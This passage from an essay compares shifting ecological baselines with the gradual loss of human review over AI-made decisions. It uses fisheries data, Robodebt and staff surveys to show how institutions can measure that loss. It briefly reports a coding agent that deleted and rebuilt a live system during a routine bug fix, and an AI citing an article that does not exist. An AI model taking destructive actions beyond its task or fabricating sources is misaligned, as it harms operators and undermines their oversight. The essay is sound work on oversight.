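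Human review controls errors in a similar way, and the licensing authority can calculate how much review it needs. Suppose a software update introduces a fault that spoils one decision in 200, or five of the 1,000 decisions made each month. Reviewers recognize the fault in 80% of the affected files they examine, and one discovery is enough to expose it. If they examine a random 30% of files, each bad decision has a 24% chance of being found, so the chance of finding at least one within a month is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

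In 2019, when staff examined 70% of decisions, they had a 98% chance of finding such a fault within a month. The chance fell to 96% in 2022 and 85% in 2024. If the authority wants a 95% chance, staff must examine about 56% of decisions. They met that threshold in 2019 and 2022 but not in 2024 or 2026, and this finding does not depend on the choice of a starting year. The 55% estimated without AI would also have been just below the threshold.

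Someone still has to choose the 95%, the month and the size of the fault. Fisheries scientists face similar choices. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, recommends a limit for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador at the total weight of spawning fish expected to produce half the maximum number of young, and acknowledges that "half" is subjective. A functional standard also gives little early warning. An authority that went from examining every file to examining 57% would still pass, although it had lost nearly all its margin above the standard. The standard is right for judging whether oversight is sufficient, but a historical comparison is better for noticing a decline in oversight.

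### The objection that no sound original state exists

Many ecologists doubt that a sound earlier state ever existed, though measuring a loss from one seems to imply that it did. People have hunted, burned and farmed for millennia. Even 1850 is a late baseline for Canada's mammals, because the Hudson's Bay Company had been trading furs since the seventeenth century. Some ecologists describe many of today's landscapes as "novel ecosystems", new combinations of species and conditions that people cannot realistically reverse. Others propose "Anthropocene baselines", which accept human influence as part of the state used for comparison. Turner writes that "in some sense there are no baselines", because everything measurable about ecosystems is shifting.

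The objection is at least as strong for institutions. In 2019, nobody independently examined 30% of the licensing authority's decisions. The staff who examined the rest may have been hurried, inconsistent or prejudiced against drivers with foreign names, and applicants may have waited for months. Anyone who treats 70% as the healthy state could end up defending all of this. A similar objection applies to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's societal systems serve human preferences fairly well.

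The usual reply is that a reference point is used to measure change and need not be a target. Statisticians compare current prices with those of a base year without aiming to restore that year's economy. Mihoub and colleagues similarly treat measuring change and defining conservation targets as separate uses of a baseline. An imperfect institution can still get worse, and people need a reference point to tell whether it has.

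This reply justifies the arithmetic, since the share of decisions that people examined fell by 57% from 2019 to 2026 however well they examined them. But we can't call that fall a loss of control without knowing something about how good the examinations were. Suppose reviewers caught 50% of the wrong decisions they examined in 2019 and 80% in 2026. The share of all wrong decisions that they caught then fell from 35% to 24%, a fall of 31%. If the 2019 reviewers had caught only 30% of the wrong decisions they examined, the share would have risen from 21% to 24%. The objection therefore shows that the authority must reconstruct how well people reviewed files in 2019, as well as how many they reviewed.

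The reply is also weaker in practice, because people easily turn reference points into targets. Collins and colleagues list defining recovery and setting harvest quotas among the uses of historical baselines, and fisheries managers often express their targets as a percentage of B0. If the licensing authority publishes 70% every year as its point of comparison, its staff and critics may come to see it as the goal. The authority can reduce this risk by also publishing a separate target based on a functional standard.

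The reply does not help if there was no earlier oversight. Suppose nobody examined routine license renewals in 2019, and staff now examine 5% of them. The percentage change from zero is undefined, and any amount of review looks like progress. Judging whether 5% is enough requires a functional standard.

### When the reference point should move

Some reference points ought to change. If an AI system becomes more reliable, people may need to check less of its work. Suppose the licensing authority accepts that 2% of its decisions will be wrong and remain uncorrected, and reviewers still catch 80% of the errors in the files they examine. If the AI system gets 4% of decisions wrong, reviewers must examine 62.5% of all decisions. If it gets 2.5% wrong, they need to examine 25%, so the 30% they examined in 2026 is enough.

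Keeping the old requirement would waste staff time that could go to harder cases. Fisheries managers can make the same mistake. FRDC, an Australian fisheries research body, explains that a fixed B0 can lead them to overfish a stock that has become less productive or underuse one that has become more productive. Such changes are common. NEFMC's *Dynamic Reference Points State of Play* (2026) reports that the rate at which fish produced young varied over time in more than half of 84 American stocks. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) studied three stocks and found that adaptive rules maintained biomass better in poor periods and raised yields in good ones. But a simulation of Alaskan pollock by A'mar and colleagues (2009), which NEFMC summarizes, found only a slight improvement from using dynamic B0.

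Even if the AI system becomes more accurate, the licensing authority's staff still need to examine about 56% of decisions to have a 95% chance of finding a new fault within a month. That chance depends on how many decisions they examine and how well they examine them, not on the system's usual error rate.

The authority also needs a measure of reliability that does not improve merely because reviewers check less. At an error rate of 4%, the AI system makes 480 errors in 12,000 decisions a year. Reviewers who examine 60% of the files and catch 80% of the errors in them find about 230. If they examine only 30%, they find about 115. The number of known errors has halved although the system is no better, and a manager could take this as a reason to cut checking again. The number of errors found per examined file would stay the same, provided the reviewers remained equally careful.

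Fisheries scientists guard against the equivalent mistake of blaming the environment for a decline that fishing caused. Methot and colleagues recommend presuming that fishing is responsible unless there is strong enough evidence that the environment changed. They list four criteria for accepting such a change, which an organization could adapt and apply before reducing its requirement for human checking.

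| Criterion for a fish stock | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The evidence of environmental change is consistent | Repeated tests on files with known answers show fewer errors |
| Several stocks have changed | Errors have fallen for several kinds of decision |
| Stock size has barely responded to changes in fishing, or the environment explains the link | The measured error rate stays low when people check more |
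| Earlier conditions are unlikely to return before the next major assessment | No planned update or change in applicants is likely to raise errors before the next review |

Managers have an interest in whether a change in productivity is accepted. Klaer and colleagues (2015), also in NEFMC's digest, note that accepting one lets managers "off the hook" for a depleted stock. A director who has already cut reviewers' posts has a similar reason to believe that the AI system needs less checking.

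Revising the point of comparison can change whether a population counts as critically depleted, as it did for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fisheries and Oceans Canada used to set the limit for critical depletion at the stock's average spawning weight in the 1980s. In 2023 it extended its model back from 1983 to 1954 and adopted a new limit. The department states that the old limit was roughly 40% higher than the new one, while its estimates of the stock since 1983 stayed largely the same. Its *Science Advisory Report 2024/046* (2024) puts the 2021 stock at 1.16 times the new limit, which would be about 0.83 times the old one. FFAW-Unifor, a fishing union that had campaigned for the revision, welcomed it in *Turning the Tide* (2023).

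By 2026 the department had classed the stock as healthy for the first time since it closed the fishery in 1992. Oceana Canada, a conservation group, objected in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that the new label was due more to changed reference points and a higher estimate of the stock than to an increase in fish. The longer record was a legitimate reason to reconsider the limit. But the department based the new limit on the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and Regular found that estimates of this size differed by about a million tonnes depending on which years' conditions were averaged.

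An organization can allow for real improvements in AI and still report how much people used to check. Methot and colleagues describe a proposal, so far untried in fisheries, to judge a stock by present conditions but use a long-term reference point to decide when managers must reduce fishing. The licensing authority could likewise lower its requirement to 25% once it had good evidence of fewer errors. Each annual report would then show the old requirement of 62.5%, the date of the change and the evidence for it, next to the 70% that people examined in 2019.

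## Reconstructing past oversight from records

The licensing authority's automatic log begins in 2024. Anyone who wants to know what share of decisions people examined in 2019, and how well they examined them, has to work it out from older records, most of which were kept for other reasons.

Ecologists have methods for reconstructing the past from records, although they often neglect them. Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet’s Future* (2020) cites a 2010 study which found that only 15% of assessments of long-term population decline used data more than 100 years old. Even a century of data is too short for the hawksbill turtle, because its numbers had already collapsed by 1800.

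### Reconstruction as a procedure

In *Unshifting the baseline*, Rodrigues, Monsarrat and colleagues (2019) propose a procedure that works for populations with very different amounts of evidence. The analyst first defines the baseline as the state the population would be in today if people had never affected it. The date that best represents this state varies between populations. Rodrigues explains in *Figuring out the total human impacts on biodiversity* (2019), an article by the fisheries research project Sea Around Us, that the team used the 1940s for Gulf grouper in the Gulf of California, just before industrial fishing began there. For bowhead whales in the Barents Sea, they went back 400 years, to before industrial whaling.

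The analyst then estimates the size of the population in that state, and can use historical data to do so. Where these are missing, the analyst can look at an area where the species is still fairly intact, or infer the figure from a better-known species. Finally, the analyst places the population in one of 11 categories according to how far it has moved from the baseline. The categories include little change, moderate or severe decreases and increases, local extinction, and arrival in a new area. Broad categories are useful when there is too little evidence to estimate a percentage.

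An organization could do the same for each type of decision it makes. It would find out when AI first affected that type, perhaps 2022 for license renewals and 2025 for complaints against drivers. It would collect records from before that date and fill gaps with figures from a similar department. If it could justify only "severe decrease" from the records, it would report that without a percentage.

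The categories should allow for increases in oversight, because old records may show that people checked less in the past than people now assume. *Historical ecology reveals the “surprising” direction and extent of shifting baselines*, a study of the Florida manatee, notes that baselines can also shift in the opposite direction from usual, so that people overestimate what they have lost.

### Schooner logs, trawl landings and trophy photographs

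*The history of ocean resources* (Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues, 2005) estimates how much cod lived on the Scotian Shelf, a group of fishing banks off Nova Scotia, in 1852. Its main source is the daily logs of 326 schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, that fished there between 1852 and 1859.

Their method relies on fish becoming harder to catch as they become scarcer. If anglers take 500 fish from a pond and their hourly catch falls by half, the pond probably held about 1,000 fish originally. The Beverly schooners' daily catch, adjusted for vessel size, fell by more than half in seven years. The researchers compared this fall with the fleet's total catch, allowed for births and natural deaths, and estimated that there were 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. When they wrote, the same waters held less than 50,000 tonnes, about 4% as much.

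The logs are credible because the people involved had different interests. Fishermen earned their share by the number of fish they landed, merchants paid by dried weight, and a federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel, so a false count would have helped nobody. Captains also recorded the catches of vessels they met at sea, so historians can check one log against another.

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on their assumptions. Changing their guess about schooners that spent only part of the season on the Shelf changed the total by less than 1%. Raising the natural death rate by half lowered the estimate by 25%, and a lower birth rate raised it by 54%. Even their lowest figure would put the recent stock at only about 5% of the 1852 stock, which had itself been fished commercially since at least 1539.

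Britain has a longer record. *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing* (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts, 2010) compiles government figures on the bottom-living fish, such as cod, haddock and plaice, that British vessels landed in England and Wales from 1889 to 2007. The raw totals are misleading because a fleet with better equipment can land as much as before from a much smaller stock. Over this period, steam replaced sail, diesel replaced steam, nets improved, and boats travelled to new waters.

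The researchers therefore corrected for effort by dividing each year's landings by the fleet's fishing power. They measured power in "smack units", where one unit is the catching power of a sailing trawler in the 1880s. A later vessel that could catch ten times as much from the same sea would count as ten units. In the 1890s landings rose, but landings per unit of power fell by about 39%. In the 1960s landings held steady only because fishing power kept growing. Landings per unit of power had been falling since 1957, about ten years before total landings collapsed, and fell by 94% over the whole period.

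Even the corrected figure can be a poor measure of fish stocks. Between the world wars it rose because vessels had moved to unexploited grounds in the Arctic and off West Africa, not because stocks at home had grown. After 1983, European quotas limited landings. From then until 2007, landings per unit of power fell by only 5%, while direct estimates of seven important kinds of fish around the United Kingdom fell by 43%. Thurstan and colleagues conclude that the figure had come to reflect the quotas more than the size of the stocks.

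Even photographs can be used to measure past change. *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds*, from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, describes how Loren McClenachan, then a doctoral student, came across hundreds of pictures in a Key West library. They showed passengers on fishing trips beside a board where the crew hung the day's largest fish. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (2009), McClenachan worked out each fish's length from the height of the boards, which had not changed, and estimated its weight from its length. She added her own photographs from 2007, for a total of 1,275 fish. The average weight fell from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007.

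The photographs show only the largest fish caught, but they can be compared over time because crews from the same two companies chose fish for display in the same way for half a century. McClenachan also checked whether fishing bans on some large species could explain the result, and still found a clear decline after excluding those species. Meanwhile, the inflation-adjusted price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48, and the number of passengers per trip did not change significantly from 1982 to 2006. Customers seem to have accepted the smaller fish as normal.

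### Which records show past oversight

Most organizations already hold several kinds of record that bear on past oversight.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Which actions an AI system could take without approval, and from what date | How often it took them |
| Approval and review logs | Who approved what, when, and how long they had the file open | Whether they read it |
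| Procedure manuals | Which checks the rules required | Whether staff made them |
| Staffing tables and job descriptions | How many people could review, and with what expertise | How they spent their time |
| Minutes | When managers dropped a check, and the reasons they gave | What they settled outside the meeting |
| Incident reports | Which errors got past the checks, and who found them | Errors that nobody found |
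| Successive versions of a policy | When a requirement changed | Whether practice changed earlier or later |

The records are most useful when placed on a single timeline, because together they can reveal what none would show alone. Suppose the licensing authority's 2021 manual required an officer to read every complaint against a driver, while the 2025 manual required it only for complaints that the AI system scored as serious. The permission settings show that the system could close other complaints by itself from March 2025, and the minutes show that managers approved this in June. The system therefore had this power for three months before any manager formally granted it.

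Old case files can also show how well reviewers caught errors. The authority could draw 1,000 files at random from those that reviewers examined in 2019 and ask experienced officers to decide each case again without seeing the outcome. If the officers conclude that the first draft of the decision was wrong in 40 cases, and the reviewers had corrected 20 of those, the detection rate in 2019 was about 50%. With only 40 errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 65%. The method works only if the files contain both the first draft and the final decision, because otherwise nobody can tell which errors the reviewers caught.

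### Correcting for volume

The number of reviews is a misleading measure of oversight, just as the number of fish landed is of fish stocks. The licensing authority recorded more reviews in 2026 than in 2019, but each took much less time, and there were more decisions to review.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| Recorded reviews | 7,000 | 10,800 | +54% |
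| Reviewer hours | 3,500 | 1,800 | −49% |
| Reviewer minutes per decision | 21 | 9 | −57% |

Of the 10,800 reviews in 2026, only 3,600 were independent examinations. In the other 7,200, staff read the AI system's recommendation and confirmed it, usually in about a minute. Reviewer minutes per consequential decision is a better measure than the number of reviews, because it does not rise when staff spread the same attention over more files. Thurstan and colleagues divided catch by fishing effort because they were studying the fish, but the authority is studying the oversight itself, so it divides reviewer effort by the number of decisions.

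Nobody recorded reviewers' hours in 2019, so the authority has to estimate them. Its staffing table lists five reviewers, who each worked 1,400 hours a year, excluding leave and training. A workload plan from that year allotted half of their time to examining files, which gives an estimate of 3,500 hours. The 2026 figure comes from the automatic log, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The authority can test the staffing method in a year for which it also has the log. Thurstan and colleagues had a similar check, because from 1924 to 1982 the government also published landings per 100 hours of trawling, and these closely matched their own series. Suppose that for 2024 the staffing method gives 2,600 hours and the log gives 2,080, which is 20% less. If the staffing method overstated the hours by the same proportion in 2019, reviewers spent 2,800 hours that year, or 16.8 minutes per decision.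 The fall to 9 minutes is then 46%. The authority should report both this figure and the uncorrected one.

Better tools require a further correction, the equivalent of smack units. If new search software lets reviewers check a driver's history in one minute instead of five, a minute of review in 2026 achieves more than a minute in 2019. To measure the difference, the authority could have staff review the same archived files with the old tools and the new ones. If they worked 1.5 times as fast with the new tools and caught as many errors, the 9 minutes would be worth 13.5 minutes of 2019 review, and the fall from 21 minutes would be 36%.

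In the British data, trawlers that moved to new grounds made the catch look healthy. Similarly, a manager who reclassifies difficult cases as "not consequential" raises the minutes per remaining decision. The authority should therefore apply the 2019 definition to every year and calculate the figure separately for each type of decision. A rule can also hold the measure steady, as the quotas did. If the authority required reviewers to keep each file open for at least nine minutes, the average would never fall below nine, however little they read.

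### Automated decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

Governments took people out of individual decisions long before generative AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened over a few decades in the Dutch agencies that awarded student grants and enforced traffic fines. At first, officials handled each case using their own judgment. Later, they entered the facts into a computer that guided the assessment. Eventually the software made the decisions, and people mainly answered questions, handled objections and worked on the system itself. Much of the caseworkers' discretion passed to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code.

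Each of these stages would leave different traces in an archive. Early application forms would have room for an official's remarks, while later ones would have only boxes to tick. Staffing tables would show fewer caseworkers over time, and more programmers and help-desk staff. An official who saw one of these changes might reasonably have thought it an improvement, since software is faster and treats similar cases alike. The change in who exercised judgment becomes obvious only when someone compares the first forms with the last.

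Australia's Robodebt scheme left a fuller record, because a Royal Commission that could compel witnesses and documents reported on it in 2023. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to claim money back from welfare recipients whose reported earnings did not match their tax records. Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The government announced an expansion in 2015 and moved the process online in 2016. The department now wrote to people asking them to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not reply, or could not find their old payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

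Averaging creates false debts for people whose work is irregular. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and received benefits in the second half. The system would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the student had correctly reported no income. A compliance officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake.

Correcting for effort, here the staff time available per case, shows how large the change was. At its height, Australia's Robodebt scheme began about 20,000 cases a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year. If that pace had continued with the same number of officers, each case would have received about 2% of the earlier staff time. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people.

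Some people could have seen the problem from the start. In December 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the minister in February 2015 raised the need for new legislation, but the later proposal to Cabinet stated that none was needed. The public could read in the May 2015 budget that the government expected large savings from checking more welfare payments, but not that caseworkers would stop verifying most of the income figures.

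Recipients had the letters from late 2016, and volunteers began collecting recipients' accounts on a website called #NotMyDebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where decisions would have been published. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. An official with access to the legal advice and the design of the scheme could therefore have identified the loss of human checks in 2015, and a persistent outsider could have done so by early 2017. The public did not see the internal documents together until the Commission published them, years after the harm.

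### What outsiders can reconstruct

Outsiders rarely have a Royal Commission's powers, but they can learn a good deal from public documents. American federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, and the Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms. The United Kingdom government, through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, asks public bodies to describe the human decisions and review that accompany each tool. Each entry gives the official account at one date, so researchers need to save each version to measure change. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of many web pages and may show, for example, when a council stopped promising that "an officer will read your application".

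An outsider can use budgets and annual reports to make a rough correction for effort. If the licensing authority's published budgets list five reviewers in 2019 and three in 2026, and its annual reports list 10,000 and 12,000 decisions, the number of reviewers per 1,000 decisions fell from 0.5 to 0.25. The outsider could report a fall of 50%, close to the 57% that the authority found from its own files, but would not know how the remaining three reviewers spent their time.

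In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how far open sources could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and AI safety, and rated 12 kinds of observable trace. Procurement records, budgets, regulatory filings and public databases of AI incidents scored high for feasibility and medium for their value in detection. Incidents can expose permissions that an organization never announced. The paper describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Outsiders could infer that the agent was able to do this without a person stopping it.

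Bollinger and colleagues see open sources as a complement to internal ones. Companies hold many of the most informative traces, such as logs of what a model did. Less will be visible from outside as organizations move AI systems from cloud services to their own machines. The researchers note that nobody has tested their framework against a confirmed loss of control, but their interviews support looking at people as well as software. As AI agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Budgets and inventories usually won't show this change, because staff positions and official procedure can stay the same.

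### How records mislead

Many records are not kept long enough to show a gradual decline. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. For the insurer described earlier, a six-month log would cover only the last three of its 25 delegations. It would show the detection rate falling by about 9%, although the total fall was 53%. An organization that deletes its logs after six months can therefore create a shifting baseline while complying with the law.

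Surviving records also tend to be flattering. People keep award applications and success stories, much as the Key West crews displayed their largest fish. These records can still be useful if the organization chose them in the same way each year. If a company has published its "most thorough review" every year since 2018, researchers can compare those reviews over time, although they show nothing about ordinary reviews. Otherwise, it is better to look for records in which people with opposing interests had reason to check each other, as with the cod logs. Payroll data, appeals and trade union complaints are often records of this kind.

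Written rules can overstate or understate past oversight. A manual may have required two officers to check every suspension, while in practice the second officer signed a week's forms in one go. An experienced clerk may also have glanced at every file without any rule requiring it. Such informal checks leave no record, and although long-serving staff may remember them, their recollections need checking too.

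A log entry proves that somebody clicked to approve a file, and its timing can sometimes show that they did not read it. If nobody can read a licensing file in less than ten minutes, a reviewer who approved one after 40 seconds did not read it. An approval after 40 minutes does not confirm a careful review, because the reviewer may have spent that time on something else.

AI systems now write many of these records. Meeting software produces minutes, and an assistant can draft a reviewer's explanation of a decision. A summary saying that the committee "considered the risks and approved the change" reads the same whether the members argued for an hour or said nothing. A file may contain a careful explanation that the reviewer never read. Even when people write down the reasons themselves, they may have taken them from an AI system, as most analysts did in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues.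 A researcher in 2035 who relied on such files could conclude that oversight had improved in the years when it declined.

Disclosure reduces this problem. For example, Bollinger and colleagues state that they used AI tools to help transcribe their interviews and identify themes, and that people conducted the interviews and made the analytical judgments. Readers can then judge how far to trust each part. Minutes should likewise include the names of the system that wrote them and anyone who corrected them.

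Records that nobody wrote, such as the layers in a bone, are harder to embellish than written accounts. In *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025) studied the ear bones of 213 New Zealand snapper, some from Māori refuse heaps up to 800 years old. These bones grow a little each day and absorb chemicals from the water, so their layers record where the fish lived. The researchers found that snapper had moved from estuaries to saltier water, a shift they link to the country's industrialization. They had no samples from between the seventeenth or eighteenth century and 1975, so the bones show that a change occurred but only roughly when.

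In an office, the closest equivalents are by-products of the work, such as document access times, searches in the case database, calendar entries and phone bills. If reviewers phoned 900 applicants in 2019 to clarify something in their files and 60 in 2026, the phone bills are evidence of a change that no one wrote down. The drop could also mean that applicants now use email, so the analyst would have to check the email records too.

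### What to start preserving now

When a British inquiry examined complaints about trawling in 1885, it could reach no firm conclusion because nobody had collected statistics. It recommended that the government start collecting them. Officials did so in 1889, and Thurstan and colleagues used the figures more than a century later. Organizations that adopt AI can similarly start keeping records of human oversight, which is easiest to do before they delegate the next task.

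The most valuable material is a random sample of complete case files. Each file should include the AI system's output, every human change, the final decision and the time each person spent. The licensing authority could keep 1,000 of its 12,000 files a year. If 4% of the drafts contain errors, that sample would include about 40 flawed drafts. A sample of 200 would include about eight, too few to estimate a detection rate. A computer should draw the sample before anyone knows how the cases turn out, so that nobody can favor cases with flattering results.

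Administrators overwrite permission settings, so the authority should save a dated copy each month and before every change to show what each AI system could do without approval. It should also keep every superseded manual and policy with the dates on which it applied, the annual staffing and workload figures, and all incident reports. For meetings that change the role of people or AI systems, it should keep the recording as well as the summary. When it replaces its software, it should record in both the old and new logs for a few months so that a later analyst can convert one into the other.

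Privacy law may limit how long the authority can store applicants' names and histories. The authority can remove identifying details, restrict access to the rest, and keep summary figures such as reviewer minutes per decision indefinitely. Someone outside the licensing department, such as an archivist or an auditor, should hold the records, because they might embarrass the managers who reduce the checks.

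## Asking staff what oversight used to be like

When informal checks left no record, the memories of long-serving staff may be the only evidence of them. Ecologists also rely on people's memories in places where nobody counted the fish or the birds. Interviews also show what people now regard as normal, which old records do not.

### Comparing the memories of different generations

The basic test is to ask people of different ages or levels of experience what the environment used to be like, or what a healthy one looks like. If baselines have shifted, younger people will describe a poorer environment as normal. But Papworth and colleagues count a difference between young and old as evidence only if the environment has really changed.

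*The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis (Jones, 2021), explains that meeting this condition requires researchers to compare people's accounts with biological data from the same years. The people they interview should also have a similar view of the present. If two villagers disagree about how many sparrows there are today, their disagreement about the 1980s may only show that one of them is a poor observer.

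The best-known field study is *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), by Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues. They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations in a region where fish stocks had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. When asked about their best day's catch of Gulf grouper, some old fishers reported 25 times as many fish as the young ones. Old fishers had had more days on which to get a lucky catch, which should make their best days somewhat better, but hardly 25 times better. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same communities had caught them. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes later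 interviews in the north of the Gulf, where older fishers also perceived a larger decline since 1970.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (Bender, Machado and colleagues, 2014) checked such memories against other data. It draws on interviews with 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, a village in southeastern Brazil. Line fishers with more than 30 years' experience named an average of 10.5 overexploited species and 11.3 depleted sites, while those with less than 16 years named two of each. Line fishers recalled that a good day's catch of bluefish was about 1,200 kg in the 1960s, compared with about 370 kg at the time of the study.

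Landing records from 1992 to 2008 also showed that the bluefish catch per hour declined. Divers who counted fish along fixed strips between 1992 and 2012 found fewer groupers and parrotfish over time, and they last saw one large species of parrotfish there in 1995. These data confirm that stocks were falling, which is what Papworth and colleagues require. But they begin about three decades after the earliest catches the fishers described, so they can't show whether the figure of 1,200 kg was accurate.

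### How strong the evidence is

Soga and Gaston collected 77 measures of perception from their 73 studies, which covered 30 countries. Thirteen of the measures gave unclear or conflicting results. Of the other 64, 55 (85.9%) showed that older or more experienced people had higher baselines, whereas chance would have produced about 32. The pattern was most consistent for depleted natural resources, mainly fish (22 of 23 measures), and appeared in 24 of 31 measures for climate change.

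The 85.9% measures how often the pattern occurs, not how far baselines have moved. The studies were too varied to combine statistically, so Soga and Gaston counted each measure as one vote for "older" or "younger", whatever the sample size or the size of the difference. A survey of 15 farmers therefore had as much weight as one of 1,500. The studies averaged only 2.0 out of 5 for quality, and none compared the people who answered with those who did not. Fisheries researchers who found no age difference may also not have published their results.

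All the studies compared age groups at a single point in time, so they cannot separate a decline in people's baselines from lasting differences between generations. About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in similar work, so applying the result to office staff is an extrapolation.

Older people have also had longer to learn. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* (Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about 84 studies of what people know about plants. Many of these studies took young people knowing less as a sign of cultural loss, but the young people might have caught up by the time they were old. Similarly, if a survey asks staff to list the checks their office has abandoned, long-serving employees would list more simply because they know more about the office, so it is better to ask everyone about the same ordinary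 task.

### Professionals who monitor change

Pauly's original essay was about scientists, whose work resembles a trained reviewer's more than fishing does. Jones tested professionals in a study with Samuel Turvey and Sarah Papworth. They interviewed 44 people who managed or monitored birds on nature reserves in England, and could form 18 pairs of people from the same reserve. On average, the more experienced member of each pair had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced member 7 years earlier.

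The researchers asked about six species, including the nightingale, which had declined by 93% in England since 1967, and the buzzard, which had increased more than ninefold. For each species, participants estimated how many pairs lived on the reserve, how many it could support at most, and how many the managers should aim for. If baselines had shifted, the more experienced people should have given higher maximums for the declining birds. Experience made no significant difference to any of the three estimates for any species.

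With only 18 pairs, the study could have missed a real difference, but Jones calculates that any difference would probably be too small to matter in practice. A more serious limitation is that the maximum was hypothetical, so a newcomer could estimate it from the habitat without knowing the reserve's past. Still, other tests on professionals have had similar results. Jones describes a study of 54 experts on Florida's coral reefs, in which neither age nor experience affected their baselines. Only 17% of them relied on their own impressions over other data when making decisions.

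A likely reason is that these people follow change as part of their job. Knowledge that older people pass on may also help. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, asked 210 residents of two Brazilian communities whether medicinal trees and shrubs had become scarcer since their childhood or first contact with them. Perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups, even beside the more degraded forest. An organization should therefore test whether its staff's norms have slid rather than assume it. Norms may slide less where everyone sees the review figures each year than where staff only process cases.

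### What people notice about their own use of AI

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how their work had changed, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used its Claude models in 59% of their daily work, and recalled using them in 28% a year earlier.

The company also analyzed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Both the logs and staff's memories show that staff delegated more. But the logs can't confirm the 28%, because they begin six months after the period that staff were recalling and measure something different.

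In the interviews, one engineer likened the gradual spread of delegation to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and eventually for the daily commute. Logs of Claude's actions would not show that the engineer had stopped questioning Claude's approach.

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its survey. The answers were not anonymous, so employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and a year is long enough to distort memories. The wording was also ambiguous. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, but some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking and others only light checking.

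People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some did so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realized it only afterwards, including one who found that the AI system had cited an article that did not exist. Participants mentioned writing short prompts, skimming summaries and watching videos while the system worked, but none of these reliably indicated poor oversight. For example, a short prompt can be precise, while users can type little more than "yes", "no" and "fix this" throughout a long exchange.

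The researchers then had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are in their checking would therefore reveal little about how well they check.

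Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. However, these ratings came from a single session. Over several years, a reviewer's use of the scale could shift, so that someone who once called checking eight files out of ten "thorough" might later say the same of checking four.

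### Designing a staff survey

The licensing authority has only three remaining reviewers, so it can interview all of them and anyone who has left. A survey suits a larger organization, such as a benefits agency where AI has drafted decisions since 2023 and 240 caseworkers approve them. Only 24 of the caseworkers were in the post before then, so a random sample of 60 would include about six of them, too few to say much about the earlier period. The agency should survey all 24, and draw 18 from those who started in 2023 or 2024 and 18 from those who started later. It should group people by when they started in the post, not by when they joined the agency.

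The questions should ask for numbers. "How carefully do you check?" lets people apply their own standard of care, which may be the very thing that has changed. The agency could instead ask how many of the last ten files they opened before approving the decision, how many out of ten they opened in their first three months, and how many out of ten a careful caseworker should open. If its case software has recorded every opened file since 2015, it can compare the answers with the log. The results might look like this:

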